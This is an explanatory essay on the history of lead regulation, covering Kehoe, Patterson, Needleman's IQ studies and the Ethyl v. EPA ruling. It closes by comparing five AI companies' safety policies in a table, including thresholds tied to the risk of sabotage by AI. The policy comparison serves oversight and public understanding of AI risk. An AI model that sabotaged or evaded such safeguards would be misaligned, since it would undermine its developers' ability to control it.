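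Kehoe pressed this point when the journal asked him to referee the 1965 paper. His letter of 16 April called Patterson's inferences "remarkably naive" and Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology, but he recommended publication so that others could see the argument "faced and demolished". He accepted that people had changed the mineral composition of their own bodies and asked whether the body could cope. He thought it could cope with lead. Needleman replies that humans had not had nearly enough time to evolve a defence, but Kehoe was asking whether the body's existing mechanisms were flexible enough, which only evidence about health could settle.

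### Two witnesses before Senator Muskie

In June 1966 both men testified to a Senate subcommittee on pollution chaired by Edmund Muskie. The Surgeon General, William Stewart, had already told the subcommittee that low exposures might do subtle harm, especially to children and pregnant women. Kehoe answered with thirty years of observations of lead workers. Where factories kept exposure below a certain point, he had detected no poisoning, shortened lives or hidden injury. He called this "not absolute proof" but "pretty good evidence". It was good evidence about working adults, but it didn't cover the children and pregnant women Stewart was most concerned about.

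Needleman portrays Kehoe as having unlimited confidence. He quotes Muskie asking, "But you are certain?" and Kehoe answering that he had more experience in the field than anyone alive. But in the stenographic transcript, Kehoe first says, "Not certain about it", and adds that he is only giving probabilities. Kehoe also conceded that modern industry put "somewhat more than natural quantities of lead" into the average man's body. He and Patterson disagreed partly over whether the amount could be a hundred times the natural level.

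Earlier in the hearing, Muskie had asked whether it would be desirable to replace lead with a nontoxic substitute that worked equally well. Kehoe did not accept the premise, saying that "we must investigate every material that we introduce into our environment" because there are unknown effects. Pressed further, he agreed that he would gladly trade a risk for certain safety. His principle was sensible, and it would have required the makers of a substitute to investigate it before anyone used it. But in 1925 he had argued that leaded gasoline should stay on sale unless someone showed an actual hazard.

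Kehoe and Patterson also disagreed about whether lead in city air was increasing. Kehoe testified that it had not increased in Cincinnati in thirty years despite growing traffic, which he attributed to better control of coal smoke. Under questioning, he agreed that lead in city air would very likely rise as traffic grew. Patterson testified about a week later and cited National Air Sampling Network figures that showed an increase in Cincinnati. Needleman adds that the early Cincinnati samples came disproportionately from industrial sites, which could have produced the apparent decline.

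Patterson also attacked the way the evidence was produced. In 1965 the Public Health Service had published a survey of lead in three cities, which it had conducted with Kehoe's laboratory and the health departments of California and Philadelphia. Patterson told the senators that a health agency violated its duties when it joined an industry in deciding whether that industry endangered the public. When Muskie asked if it was logical to classify lead levels as natural, typical or contaminated, he replied, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead."

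California soon gave him some support. At Patterson's urging, the governor had the state's health officials re-examine the survey's measurements. According to Patterson, their 1967 report on the same data reversed their earlier position, naming leaded gasoline as the source of lead in city air and accepting that it raised the amount in city dwellers' blood.

### Lost contracts and two Academy reports

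Oil companies had given Patterson about $200,000 over nine years, which paid for much of his ocean research. The American Petroleum Institute, their trade association, ended its support after he blamed gasoline for the lead in seawater and snow. The Public Health Service did not renew his contract either. Patterson said that visitors from Ethyl had earlier tried to "buy me out" by offering to fund research that would favour them, and that Caltech trustees had tried to have him fired. Both claims come largely from his own recollections. He continued his research with funding from other government agencies, including the National Science Foundation.

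In 1970 the Environmental Protection Agency commissioned a study of airborne lead from the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government. Needleman writes that the Academy's staff chose the panel by asking people they knew for names. The staff left out Patterson and John Goldsmith, an epidemiologist who had worked on California's reassessment. Kehoe and scientists from du Pont and Ethyl became consultants, and a du Pont scientist wrote the sections on adult epidemiology and lead additives. When scientists complained, the Academy's staff answered that experts served as individuals, whoever employed them. That rule is defensible, but it didn't justify excluding Patterson.

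In its 1972 report, the panel found no conclusive evidence that air with less than about 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre raised the amount in people's blood. Average levels in two of the three cities in the 1965 survey were below that. The panel also found no evidence of toxicity at low levels. The industry presented the report as a clean bill of health, much as the press had treated the 1926 committee's findings.

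Patterson was a member of the Academy's next lead committee, which printed his dissent as a separate chapter of its 1980 report. He argued that modern people's cells contained such high concentrations of lead that harm was very probable. Needleman, an admirer, calls this claim "semi-scientific". Patterson also predicted that lead would disrupt the biochemical systems that use calcium, and in 1988 other researchers found that tiny amounts of lead activated an enzyme in one of these systems. But his main objection to the majority did not depend on proof of injury. He thought it "intrinsically wrong" to mine millions of tons of a poison each year and spread it where people live, and he wanted manufacturers, in "as short a time as feasible", to stop making products that spread it.

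## How did Herbert Needleman find harm in children who were not visibly poisoned?

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and child psychiatrist, studied children who had absorbed lead but showed no sign of poisoning, a group neither Patterson nor Kehoe had studied.

Doctors already knew that large doses of lead damage children's brains. Symptoms such as abdominal pain, clumsiness and headaches typically appear at about 60 µg/dL, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*. Doctors were less sure whether lower levels were harmless or did damage that nobody had looked for. In 1943 the neurologist Randolph Byers suggested that undiagnosed lead poisoning might explain some children's trouble at school. The Lead Industries Association then threatened him with a million-dollar lawsuit, according to Needleman's combative account of his own career, *Salem Comes to the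 National Institutes of Health* (1992).

### Why blood tests missed past exposure

Blood tests mostly measure recent exposure to lead, so comparing schoolchildren's blood lead with their IQ scores can miss harm from earlier exposure. Weinhold (2005) explains in *Challenging Assumptions about Lead and IQ* that the lead in children's blood peaks at about age two, then declines as they put their hands in their mouths less. Effects on IQ don't become detectable until age four or five. For example, two children whose blood contained 50 and 15 µg/dL at age two might both be at 15 by age seven. Researchers who relied on a blood test at seven would treat them as equally exposed, and would not connect any lasting damage in the first child with lead.

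Teeth provide a longer record of lead exposure because dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, takes up lead and retains it. Children shed their first teeth at about the age when they start school. In 1972 Needleman reported that inner-city children in Philadelphia had more lead in their dentine than suburban children. He joked that he paid more for baby teeth than the tooth fairy did, according to Environmental Health News' *Reflections upon the death of a hero*. But a tooth cannot show exactly when a child absorbed the lead, and researchers cannot easily convert its lead content into a blood level.

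### The 1979 study

Needleman's team asked for shed teeth from 3,329 first- and second-graders in Chelsea and Somerville, two cities next to Boston, and about 70% supplied at least one. The researchers tested 270 children whose tooth lead was near the top or bottom of the range. They then excluded children for reasons such as a past head injury, diagnosed lead poisoning, or a family that spoke a language other than English at home, which left 58 children with high lead and 100 with low lead. The results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979).

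The high-lead children had an average IQ of 102.1, compared with 106.6 for the low-lead children. They also did worse on verbal subtests, three other measures of hearing or speech processing, and a measure of attention. IQ varies by about 15 points from child to child, so two groups of this size could easily differ by 2 or 3 points by chance. The 4.5-point gap was probably not due to chance, but the IQ result alone was not overwhelming evidence.

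The teachers' ratings covered many more children, over 2,000, including those with middling amounts of lead. The teachers, who did not know anyone's lead level, answered 11 questions about each child's classroom behaviour, and the high-lead children did significantly worse on nine. Teachers were about twice as likely to describe them as distractible, disorganised or less able to follow directions. The share of poor ratings also tended to rise with each step up in tooth lead, a pattern that a bad choice of the two extreme groups could not easily produce.

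The main difficulty was confounding, where something else explains both the lead and the low scores. Poorer families, for instance, may be more likely to live near heavy traffic or with peeling lead paint, and their children may score lower for other reasons. The team recorded 39 other variables and reported that none explained the differences. Its main analysis adjusted for five of them: the parents' IQ, the father's socioeconomic status, and the mother's education, age at the child's birth and number of pregnancies. According to The Pump Handle, a public-health blog, the two groups were already similar in race, birth weight and parents' IQ.

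The high-lead children's blood lead had averaged about 35 µg/dL, less than half the 80 that Kehoe considered the threshold for poisoning. The low-lead children also had lead in their bodies, so comparing the two groups would not have shown any harm that both had suffered.

In 1990 the team reported on the 132 of the original 270 children it had traced as young adults. The federal Coordinating Council on Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention, in *Herbert L. Needleman, M.D.*, summarises the result as a higher risk of reading disabilities and of failing to graduate from high school. After adjustment for other factors, those with high tooth lead had about seven times the odds of dropping out. The follow-up was good evidence that the difference had lasted but poor evidence of its size, because the team had lost track of half the original group and, with so few people, the margin of error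 ran from 1.4 times to about 40 times.

### Ernhart's objections

Claire Ernhart, a psychologist at Case Western Reserve University, was the study's most persistent critic. She had found a link between lead and IQ in a 1974 paper on Black preschool children on Long Island. In 1981 she reported that the effect was no longer significant once the children reached first grade, and criticised Needleman's study in the same paper. Needleman replied that her figures still showed a significant link with lead levels at school age, which she had dismissed as chance. Sandra Scarr, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, later joined her.

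They objected to how Needleman chose his subjects. If he had excluded children after seeing their IQs, he could have created the gap himself, and Scarr alleged that he had decided case by case. Needleman later produced computer code, repeated 24 times in his printouts, that removed children based on head injury, past lead poisoning and home language. He considered this conclusive proof that he had set the criteria before the study began. The code suggests that he applied them mechanically, but it can't show when he chose them. Hugh Pitcher, an econometrician who had analysed the data at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gave a better answer. He told Begley (1992), for the *Newsweek* article *Lead, Lies and Data Tape*, that the reasons for exclusion were in the study's protocol and that the children were selected before the researchers knew their IQs.

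The critics also said Needleman should have adjusted for the children's age. He answered that the IQ test already adjusts for age and that Ernhart had not controlled for it in her own 1981 paper. Ernhart thought the test's adjustment was insufficient, and her failure to control for age in her own paper did not invalidate that criticism.

Joel Schwartz, an EPA scientist, settled both points more directly by redoing the analysis. When he added age to the model, he found "essentially identical results". Education Week (1992) reported that the conclusions also held when he put back about 100 excluded children and included other variables.

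Critics also complained that Needleman had run many tests, some of which would show a difference by chance. That is a fair worry about any single result. Chance is a less plausible explanation for differences in nine of the 11 teacher ratings, although one teacher's answers about the same child are not independent of each other.

The EPA had to judge the dispute when it began revising its air standard for lead in 1982. An expert committee concluded in 1983 that Needleman's results neither supported nor refuted an effect of low-level lead, and it was no more satisfied with Ernhart's. Needleman and the EPA's policy office then reanalysed his data. The agency's advisers accepted the finding, and called the study "pioneering", only after those reanalyses had confirmed the link between tooth lead and IQ. Needleman, however, writes as though the advisers had simply reviewed the charges and dismissed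 them.

Ernhart acknowledged receiving about $60,000 a year in research money from a lead and zinc industry group for about six years. By Needleman's account, the grants began shortly after her 1981 paper, so she had published her doubts before she received the money. She and Scarr both testified for the industry. Scarr had earlier sat on the government committee that reviewed Needleman's work for the EPA. Schwartz and Pitcher did their reanalyses as EPA scientists, so they were independent of the industry but not of an agency that was regulating lead. Needleman had funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and was a leading advocate of tighter limits.

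### The misconduct charges of 1991

In 1990 the Justice Department asked Needleman to help with a lawsuit over lead pollution at Midvale, Utah. Ernhart and Scarr, witnesses for the defence, spent two days examining his printouts. The case ended in a $63 million settlement, but the two psychologists wrote up their objections, and a lawyer whose firm had represented Ethyl and du Pont sent the document to the NIH. In October 1991, on the NIH's instructions, the University of Pittsburgh opened an inquiry into whether Needleman had committed scientific misconduct.

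Needleman demanded a public hearing and sued to get one. In April 1992 he cross-examined both critics before an audience of scientists and reporters. Ernhart would not say who was paying her legal bills. Scarr agreed with the chairman that she had grounds for suspicion but "no specific charges of misconduct".

The federal review came last. The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Annual Report 1994* (1995) names Needleman when it records that the office accepted the university's finding of no misconduct. The report gives the details in a case summary that closely matches his case but names no one.

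| Date | Body | Finding on misconduct | Faults and recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1991 | University inquiry panel | No fraud, falsification or plagiarism, but it could not rule out misrepresentation | Selection of children lacked rigour; statistical model "questionable" |
| May 1992 | University hearing board | No evidence of misconduct (unanimous) | Needleman should correct the published description of his procedures and open the full data to any interested scholar |
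| Early 1994 | Office of Research Integrity | Evidence insufficient for a finding of misconduct | Procedures inaccurately reported; three points misplotted on a graph that supported his hypothesis |

People reported the federal result very differently. Sklaroff (1994), in *Health Column*, began by saying that Needleman had "misrepresented his work in several journal articles". *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water* (1994), a summary in the advocacy group publication LEAD Action News, mentioned criticism of "a few methodological and reporting issues". Both descriptions are defensible. The errors were real, and Needleman did not mention in his 1992 essay that the hearing board had asked for corrections. He had also refused for years to give his data to the lead industry because he expected its technicians to distort them. His fear was understandable, but his refusal kept the data from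 the people with the strongest motive to find his mistakes.

The inquiries mainly concerned whether Needleman had been dishonest, and his accusers failed to prove that he had. Schwartz's reanalysis is better evidence than any acquittal on the separate question of whether lead had lowered the children's scores. An obituary of Needleman in Valley News reported that the federal investigators did not find that his mistakes had influenced his final conclusions.

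The process still hurt him. He told Goodman, in *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*, that he had "no original ideas" while the case was pending. When the law leaves critics to prove harm, an attack on a leading critic can delay the proof even if the attack fails. In this case the delay probably mattered little, because other researchers had already produced newer evidence. Schwartz said in 1992 that the EPA no longer used the 1979 study, since newer research had found effects at lower levels.

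### Did later studies find the same thing?

Needleman and the statistician Constantine Gatsonis combined twelve later studies in 1990 and found strong evidence of impairment. *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence* describes a more cautious 1994 review, in which Stuart Pocock and colleagues examined 26 studies and concluded that low-level lead may cause a small IQ deficit, but that researchers still had to consider other explanations.

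The best way to reduce that doubt was to follow children from birth, testing their blood repeatedly and recording their circumstances. In one such study, researchers in Rochester, New York, tested children's blood seven times between the ages of six months and five years. *Recent Developments in Low-Level Lead Exposure and Intellectual Impairment in Children* reports that IQ fell by 0.46 points for each extra microgram per decilitre (µg/dL) of lifetime average blood lead. The researchers adjusted for nine factors, including the mother's IQ, household income and conditions in the home, which they scored during visits. The loss per microgram was larger below 10 µg/dL than above.

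In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled the data on 1,333 children from seven studies of this kind in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Kosovo. They estimated that if a child's blood lead is b instead of a, the loss of IQ is roughly

2.7 × ln(b/a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of blood lead therefore costs about 1.9 points. A rise from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL costs about 4 points, but a further rise from 10 to 20 costs only about 2. If this is right, much of the damage occurs at levels that doctors used to consider safe.

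Ernhart had run one of the seven studies and was originally a co-investigator on the pooled analysis. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that the team had several measures of each child's exposure but focused on the one most strongly linked to IQ, a blood test taken around the time of the IQ test. She suspected that this measure reflected social conditions that the analysis had not controlled for well.

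Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that the investigators, including Ernhart, had agreed on this rule beforehand. Agreeing in advance prevents people from changing the rule to suit the result, but choosing the strongest of several associations still tends to exaggerate the effect. They also replied, more convincingly, that several other studies had found later blood levels to be better predictors than early ones. This was unexpected, since researchers had based the tooth studies on the assumption that the peak at age two did most of the damage.

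Kenny Crump and colleagues reanalysed the pooled data in 2013. They found errors and some questionable decisions, but their results broadly supported the original conclusions. In 2019, Lanphear's team published an *Erratum* that corrected IQ and blood lead figures for the children from Boston, but the estimates barely changed.

None of these studies assigned children to lead exposure at random, which would be unethical. The closest was a trial that gave 780 children who had already absorbed lead either a drug that lowers blood lead or a placebo. The drug did not raise their IQs. This could mean that lead had not caused the deficits or that the damage was already permanent, so the trial doesn't settle whether lead was the cause. The case for causation is now strong, based on similar results in different countries, after adjustment for the most plausible alternative explanations, and on laboratory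 evidence that lead interferes with the brain.

Researchers have not found a level below which the effect disappears. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* describes a study of over 4,000 American children in which maths and reading scores fell as blood lead rose, even among those below 5 µg/dL. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) states that "no safe blood lead level in children has been identified". Since 2021 it has used 3.5 µg/dL to decide which children need follow-up, a number it chose because only about one young child in 40 exceeds it, not because lower levels are harmless. Researchers have not shown that every trace of lead is harmful. To do so, they would need to compare children with almost no lead, and even 3.5 µg/dL is far above the estimated level in preindustrial children.

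### Why doctors could not see the effect

Patterson argued that lead poisoning is a matter of degree, and Needleman measured degrees of it too small for a doctor to notice. A child who scores 102 on an IQ test is not ill, and nobody knows what the same child would have scored with less lead. Researchers can see the effect only by comparing large groups of children.

The effect can still be large for a population. American children's average blood lead fell from 15 µg/dL in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s. That difference amounts to about 4 IQ points per child on the pooled estimate. Among a million children with an average IQ of 100 and the usual spread of scores, about 23,000 score below 70, a common cutoff for intellectual disability. If the average falls to 96 with the same spread, that number rises to about 42,000, while the number above 130 falls from 23,000 to about 12,000.

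Nobody could say which of the 42,000 children would have scored above 70 with less lead. Their parents could not have shown that gasoline had injured them, and a doctor examining them one at a time would not have diagnosed lead poisoning. The evidence of harm could only be statistical, and opponents can nearly always suggest another factor that the researchers should have considered. Under a rule that counted only recognised cases of poisoning, none of the one million would have been counted as harmed.

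## What legal rule allowed leaded gasoline to be restricted before harm was proved?

When Needleman's study appeared in 1979, American law already allowed the government to restrict leaded gasoline without proof that it had injured people. In 1925 the Surgeon General could only investigate and advise. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA control or ban a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", or if they would significantly impair a device for controlling car emissions that was in general use or soon would be.

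Congress wrote the law with lead in mind. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*, Representative Harley Staggers assured a colleague that the government would be able to order lead out of gasoline for the first time. The House bill would have required the EPA to make "specific findings" first, and Staggers explained that the agency would have to prove the danger with facts. The Senate's looser version became law. It required the EPA to consider the relevant medical and scientific evidence, but the only finding the agency had to make was that banning an additive would not result in the use of an equally dangerous substitute.

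### The catalytic converter

The EPA acted first to protect the catalytic converter, a device that removes carbon monoxide and other pollutants from exhaust. Lead ruins it by coating the catalyst. In January 1973 the agency required many filling stations to sell lead-free gasoline, and a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the main requirements the next year. The agency had to show that lead damaged converters, which was far easier than showing that it harmed people. Most cars from the 1975 model year onward had converters and needed lead-free gasoline.

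Older cars could still use leaded gasoline. It made up about 90% of American gasoline production in 1976, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The EPA relied on the health ground to reduce lead in that fuel. In November 1973 it ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of all their gasoline in yearly steps, to 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979.

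Some officials were suspicious of the order of events. Merlin DuVal, the assistant secretary for health at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, complained that the EPA had already decided to remove lead for other reasons and was now asking whether a health hazard could justify removing it sooner. He saw no firm evidence that lead in gasoline had poisoned anyone.

### The evidence before the EPA

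The EPA's first attempt to make a health case against leaded gasoline failed. In February 1972 it proposed that more than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air endangered the public. Its scientists had used an equation to predict blood lead from the air people breathed, but critics pointed out that it ignored large differences in diet. The agency dropped the equation and made a more modest argument, which depended on whether gasoline added significantly to the lead people already absorbed from food, water and paint. The total was already too high for some people, and gasoline was the easiest source to control.

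The agency chose 40 µg/dL of blood as a warning level, half of Kehoe's threshold for poisoning. It did not claim that people became ill at 40. Using Kehoe's own experiments, it then estimated how much airborne lead would bring someone to that level. One of his volunteers had reached 40 µg/dL on 600 micrograms of lead a day in food, of which the body absorbs about a tenth, or 60 micrograms. An ordinary diet supplied up to 30 of those 60. Someone who breathes 20 cubic metres of air a day and absorbs 30% of the lead in it would get the other 30 from air containing 5 micrograms per cubic metre:

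20 × 5 × 0.30 = 30

Parts of several large cities had air that bad.

Two experiments supported the estimate. In one, volunteer prisoners breathed air with 10.9 micrograms of lead per cubic metre for 18 weeks, and their average blood lead rose from about 20 to 37 µg/dL. Men on the same diet in cleaner air showed no significant change. In the other, researchers put lead isotopes in a man's food to distinguish it from the lead he inhaled. With 2 micrograms per cubic metre in the air, 28% of the lead in his blood came from breathing. This was close to the 29% predicted by the EPA's calculation, but the researchers had only preliminary results from one other man.

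Surveys of the public gave less consistent results. A study of seven cities found no significant relation between the lead in a city's air and the lead in its residents' blood, and only three of the 1,935 people tested had blood lead levels of 40 µg/dL or more. Within each metropolitan area, however, people in the city had more lead in their blood than people in the suburbs. Women living 3.7 metres from a busy highway averaged 23.1 µg/dL, compared with 17.4 µg/dL for women living 38 metres away.

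The EPA also argued that small children swallowed lead from exhaust that had settled in dust and dirt. It called this a hypothesis and acknowledged that peeling paint was the main cause of recognised lead poisoning in children.

### The court's reading of "endanger"

Ethyl, du Pont and other companies sued. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit threw out the rule as arbitrary by two votes to one. The panel wanted a chain of scientific facts or reasoning that led "ineluctably" to the conclusion that lead emissions would endanger health. All nine judges then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four on 19 March 1976. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

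The companies argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, answered that danger doesn't require actual harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town and still leave it unscathed. Ethyl also argued that harm must at least be probable. Wright declined to set a single probability threshold because danger depends on both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A small risk of a grave harm could therefore justify regulation, as could a large risk of a lesser one. He limited this rule in a footnote, saying that even a certain harm might be too trivial to count and that an extremely remote disaster might need little attention. The EPA's finding of a "significant risk" of widespread lead poisoning was enough to justify regulation.

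Wright also wrote that scientists usually want to be 95% certain before they accept a result, whereas a civil court needs only to find a claim more likely true than not. (A 5% significance test limits how often chance alone would produce a result, which is not the same as being 95% certain of it.) The court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" from regulators. They could rely on incomplete data and suspected relationships, but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

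Ethyl's other main argument was that lead from gasoline had to be dangerous "in and of itself" before it could be restricted. Wright replied with a hypothetical case in which air and food each contribute 30 µg/dL to a person's blood. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 would be. If regulators had to judge each source separately, they could never control either one.

The EPA still bore the burden of proof after the ruling. Ethyl did not have to prove that its product was safe, and companies could keep selling leaded gasoline until the agency met its burden. But the standard of proof was now lower, and the agency, not the manufacturer, judged whether the evidence met it. The court asked only whether the EPA's decision had a rational basis, and Wright wrote that the court might equally have upheld a decision not to regulate. A comment on the decision in Environmental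 Law Reporter said he had gone to "great lengths" to make this kind of prediction look like ordinary agency work.

### The dissent

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, joined by two others, did not object to precaution itself or to the EPA considering lead from all sources together, but he wanted the agency to show that gasoline added a measurable amount and that this addition caused a significant hazard. He argued that all real assessment of risk rests on facts. Americans had burned leaded gasoline for 50 years, so he thought evidence of any harm it would cause should already exist.

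Wilkey also accused the agency of using evidence selectively. It had dismissed the comparison between New York and Philadelphia because diets might differ, yet it relied on comparisons between cities and their suburbs. He doubted that people in Harlem ate the same food as people in wealthy Scarsdale. That was a good objection to the surveys, but it did not apply to the prisoners, who all ate the same diet. His argument from 50 years of use was weaker. Nobody had looked for subtle effects during most of that time, and by the majority's account, emissions had been at their current level for no more than 20 years.

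Wilkey's procedural complaint was stronger. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA over its delays, and in October 1973 the court gave the agency 30 days to decide. Some of the studies the EPA then cited had appeared only that month. The majority replied that the studies were in a public file, but that file held hundreds of documents, and a company could not easily know which ones the agency would use. Wilkey called the result "a blind stab through a curtain of ignorance". The fourth dissenter, Judge George MacKinnon, would have sent the rule back to the EPA for more comment and a better explanation.

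### Lead and benzene in 1980

Four years later, two courts ruled within a week of each other on how much a regulator must show. On 27 June 1980, in *Lead Industries Association v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit upheld a national limit of 1.5 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air, far below the roughly 100 micrograms that Kehoe had considered safe.

The EPA had calculated its limit for lead in air from the amount of lead that children could safely have in their blood. It took 30 µg/dL as the highest safe level for a child, and calculated that the average had to be 15 to keep 99.5% of children below it. Sources other than air accounted for about 12, which left 3 for air. Each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air added about 2 µg/dL to the blood, so the limit was 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5 µg/m³. The industry argued that the agency could guard only against effects known to be clearly harmful. Wright, again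 writing for the court, disagreed because Congress had required a margin of safety, and waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose of that margin. The court also held that the EPA could not consider the cost of compliance when setting the limit.

On 2 July the Supreme Court decided the benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe, so it chose the lowest level it considered feasible. The Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. The leading opinion, which only four justices joined in whole or part, held that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death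 might be significant, while a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer clearly would not be.

The lead and benzene decisions are partly compatible. The EPA had also claimed that lead posed a significant risk, and the benzene opinion let OSHA use cautious assumptions when estimating risk. OSHA had to prove only that a significant risk probably existed, not that workers would probably get cancer. But the Court did not let the agency presume that any exposure was dangerous. The requirement made OSHA produce better evidence, but it also delayed the stricter limit. The agency did not restore the limit of 1 part per million until 1987, when it estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers.

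### The precautionary reading since 1976

Congress endorsed the *Ethyl* decision in 1977 by replacing "will endanger" with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. The EPA used this language in 2009 to find that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and the D.C. Circuit relied on *Ethyl* when it upheld that finding in 2012. In October 2023 the agency made a similar finding about lead from small aircraft, many of which still burn leaded fuel.

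The precautionary reading has limits. Another 1977 amendment required companies to show, before selling certain new additives, that they would not damage emission controls. Ethyl showed this for MMT, an additive containing manganese, but the EPA refused permission because it was unsure about the health effects. In 1995 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Ethyl because this part of the law concerned only emission controls. To restrict an additive on health grounds, the EPA still had to make the case that it endangered people.

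The *Ethyl* majority partly deferred to the EPA's reading of an unclear statute, a practice the Supreme Court told judges to stop in 2024. That deference matters less for the meaning of "endanger" under the 1977 wording. In February 2026 the EPA rescinded its greenhouse-gas finding, arguing mainly that the Act did not authorise it to regulate vehicles to address global climate change. States and environmental groups challenged the decision in court. The dispute is mostly about which dangers the law covers, not whether regulators must wait for proof of harm.

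### The phase-down and its results

After delays, the limit of 0.5 grams per gallon took full effect in 1980. The Reagan administration considered relaxing the rules but tightened them in 1982. By then, national surveys had begun to show blood lead falling as lead was removed from gasoline. Annest and colleagues (1983) reported that Americans' average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, from 14.6 to 9.2 µg/dL, while the use of lead in gasoline fell by about half. Pirkle and colleagues (1994) found that the average had dropped to 2.8 µg/dL by 1988–1991. Gasoline does not explain the whole decline, because food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans during this period. But blood lead had followed gasoline lead closely, even through seasonal changes in driving, which is hard to explain if exhaust contributed as little as the industry claimed.

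In 1985 the EPA cut the limit for leaded gasoline from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1, effective in January 1986. Its economists, including Joel Schwartz and Hugh Pitcher, who had reanalysed Needleman's data, estimated the effects in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985). These are their figures for 1986:

| Effect of the 1985 rule | Billions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in adults | 5.90 |
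| Less vehicle maintenance | 0.91 |
| Children's medical care and remedial education | 0.60 |
| Less of other pollutants | 0.22 |
| Better fuel economy | 0.19 |
| **Total benefits** | **7.82** |
| **Extra refining costs** | **0.61** |

The figure for children came from an estimate that 172,000 fewer children would have more than 25 µg/dL of lead in their blood, saving about $3,500 each. It left out lasting losses of earnings from lower IQ. The link between lead and blood pressure was new, and the EPA did not base its decision on it. Without the blood pressure benefits, the total was still $1.92 billion, over three times the cost. Part of that came from protecting catalytic converters, because some drivers were putting cheaper leaded fuel into cars that needed unleaded.

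Congress banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles from 1996. Some of the replacements for lead were harmful. When the *Ethyl* court approved the first cuts, it accepted the EPA's estimate that refiners' main substitute would only slightly slow a decline in certain cancer-causing emissions. Refiners later added MTBE, another octane booster. The legal scholar Thomas McGarity describes how it polluted groundwater that cities used for drinking. He argues that the EPA had ample authority to prevent this but did not.

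### Did Patterson and Needleman overturn the Kehoe paradigm?

Needleman reasonably calls Patterson "the primary scientific force" in changing how people understood lead's toxicity, but the law changed for other reasons too. Patterson testified in 1966 to the subcommittee of Edmund Muskie, who later led the Senate's work on the 1970 Act. The Senate's looser wording prevailed over the House's. Patterson's testimony and the Surgeon General's warning at the same hearings may each have influenced that choice, but Congress was also responding to smog and wider public concern about pollution.

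The 1976 court's view of natural lead was much closer to Kehoe's than to Patterson's. Wright wrote that everyone had between 10 and 40 µg/dL of lead in their blood, even where the air contained almost none, and he treated lead in food as coming from the soil and beyond control. Patterson had estimated the natural level at less than 1 µg/dL. The EPA won without refuting Kehoe's baseline because it needed to show only that gasoline added significantly to the total. Patterson's field did contribute the method of tracing lead isotopes through volunteers' bodies. George Wetherill, one of the researchers who used it, was a geochemist who had worked on dating rocks.

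Needleman's 1979 study came too late to influence the 1970 Act, the 1973 rule or the 1976 ruling. His earlier paper on lead in Philadelphia children's teeth was among the late evidence that divided the judges. The majority said this evidence had played no role in the EPA's decision, while Wilkey called it crucial. The EPA mentioned possible effects on children's behaviour at lead levels too low to cause visible poisoning, but gave them little weight. In the 1980s, Needleman's findings strengthened the case for further cuts.

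The catalytic converter would probably have ended most use of leaded gasoline as drivers replaced their old cars, even if nobody had proved that lead harmed children. The health rule removed much of the lead sooner. That rule depended on a statute that let the EPA act on a risk, and a lawsuit that forced the agency to decide. Kehoe's own measurements supplied part of the evidence.

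## What must be shown before an AI company restricts its own model?

The EPA could order refiners to take lead out of gasoline because Congress had specified what the agency had to show. An AI company that restricts its own model mostly follows a policy it wrote and can rewrite. These policies differ in how uncertain a company must be about a model's safety, or how much danger it must find, before it tightens its safeguards.

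### Five companies' rules

Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December 2026. The other four frameworks in the table are 2025 editions.

| Company | What triggers stronger safeguards | If the evidence is inconclusive | Who decides | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Varies by threshold: a plausible risk for sabotage by AI, a finding by the company for automated research | No general rule | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Policy, safety goals, and a redacted risk report every three to six months |
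| OpenAI (April 2025) | A finding that a model has "High" or "Critical" capability | A judgement call; OpenAI has treated several models as High | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Framework and a report on each major model |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | An alert set below each "critical capability level" | The early alert leaves a margin for error | Internal safety and compliance councils | Framework and model reports |
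| Meta (February 2025) | A finding that a model gives significant help towards a catastrophe, or would "uniquely enable" one | A judgement call | Senior managers | Framework and some test results |
| xAI (August 2025) | Scores on chosen tests, such as answering 1 in 20 forbidden questions | A score within the limit is enough | Company management | Framework and some test results |

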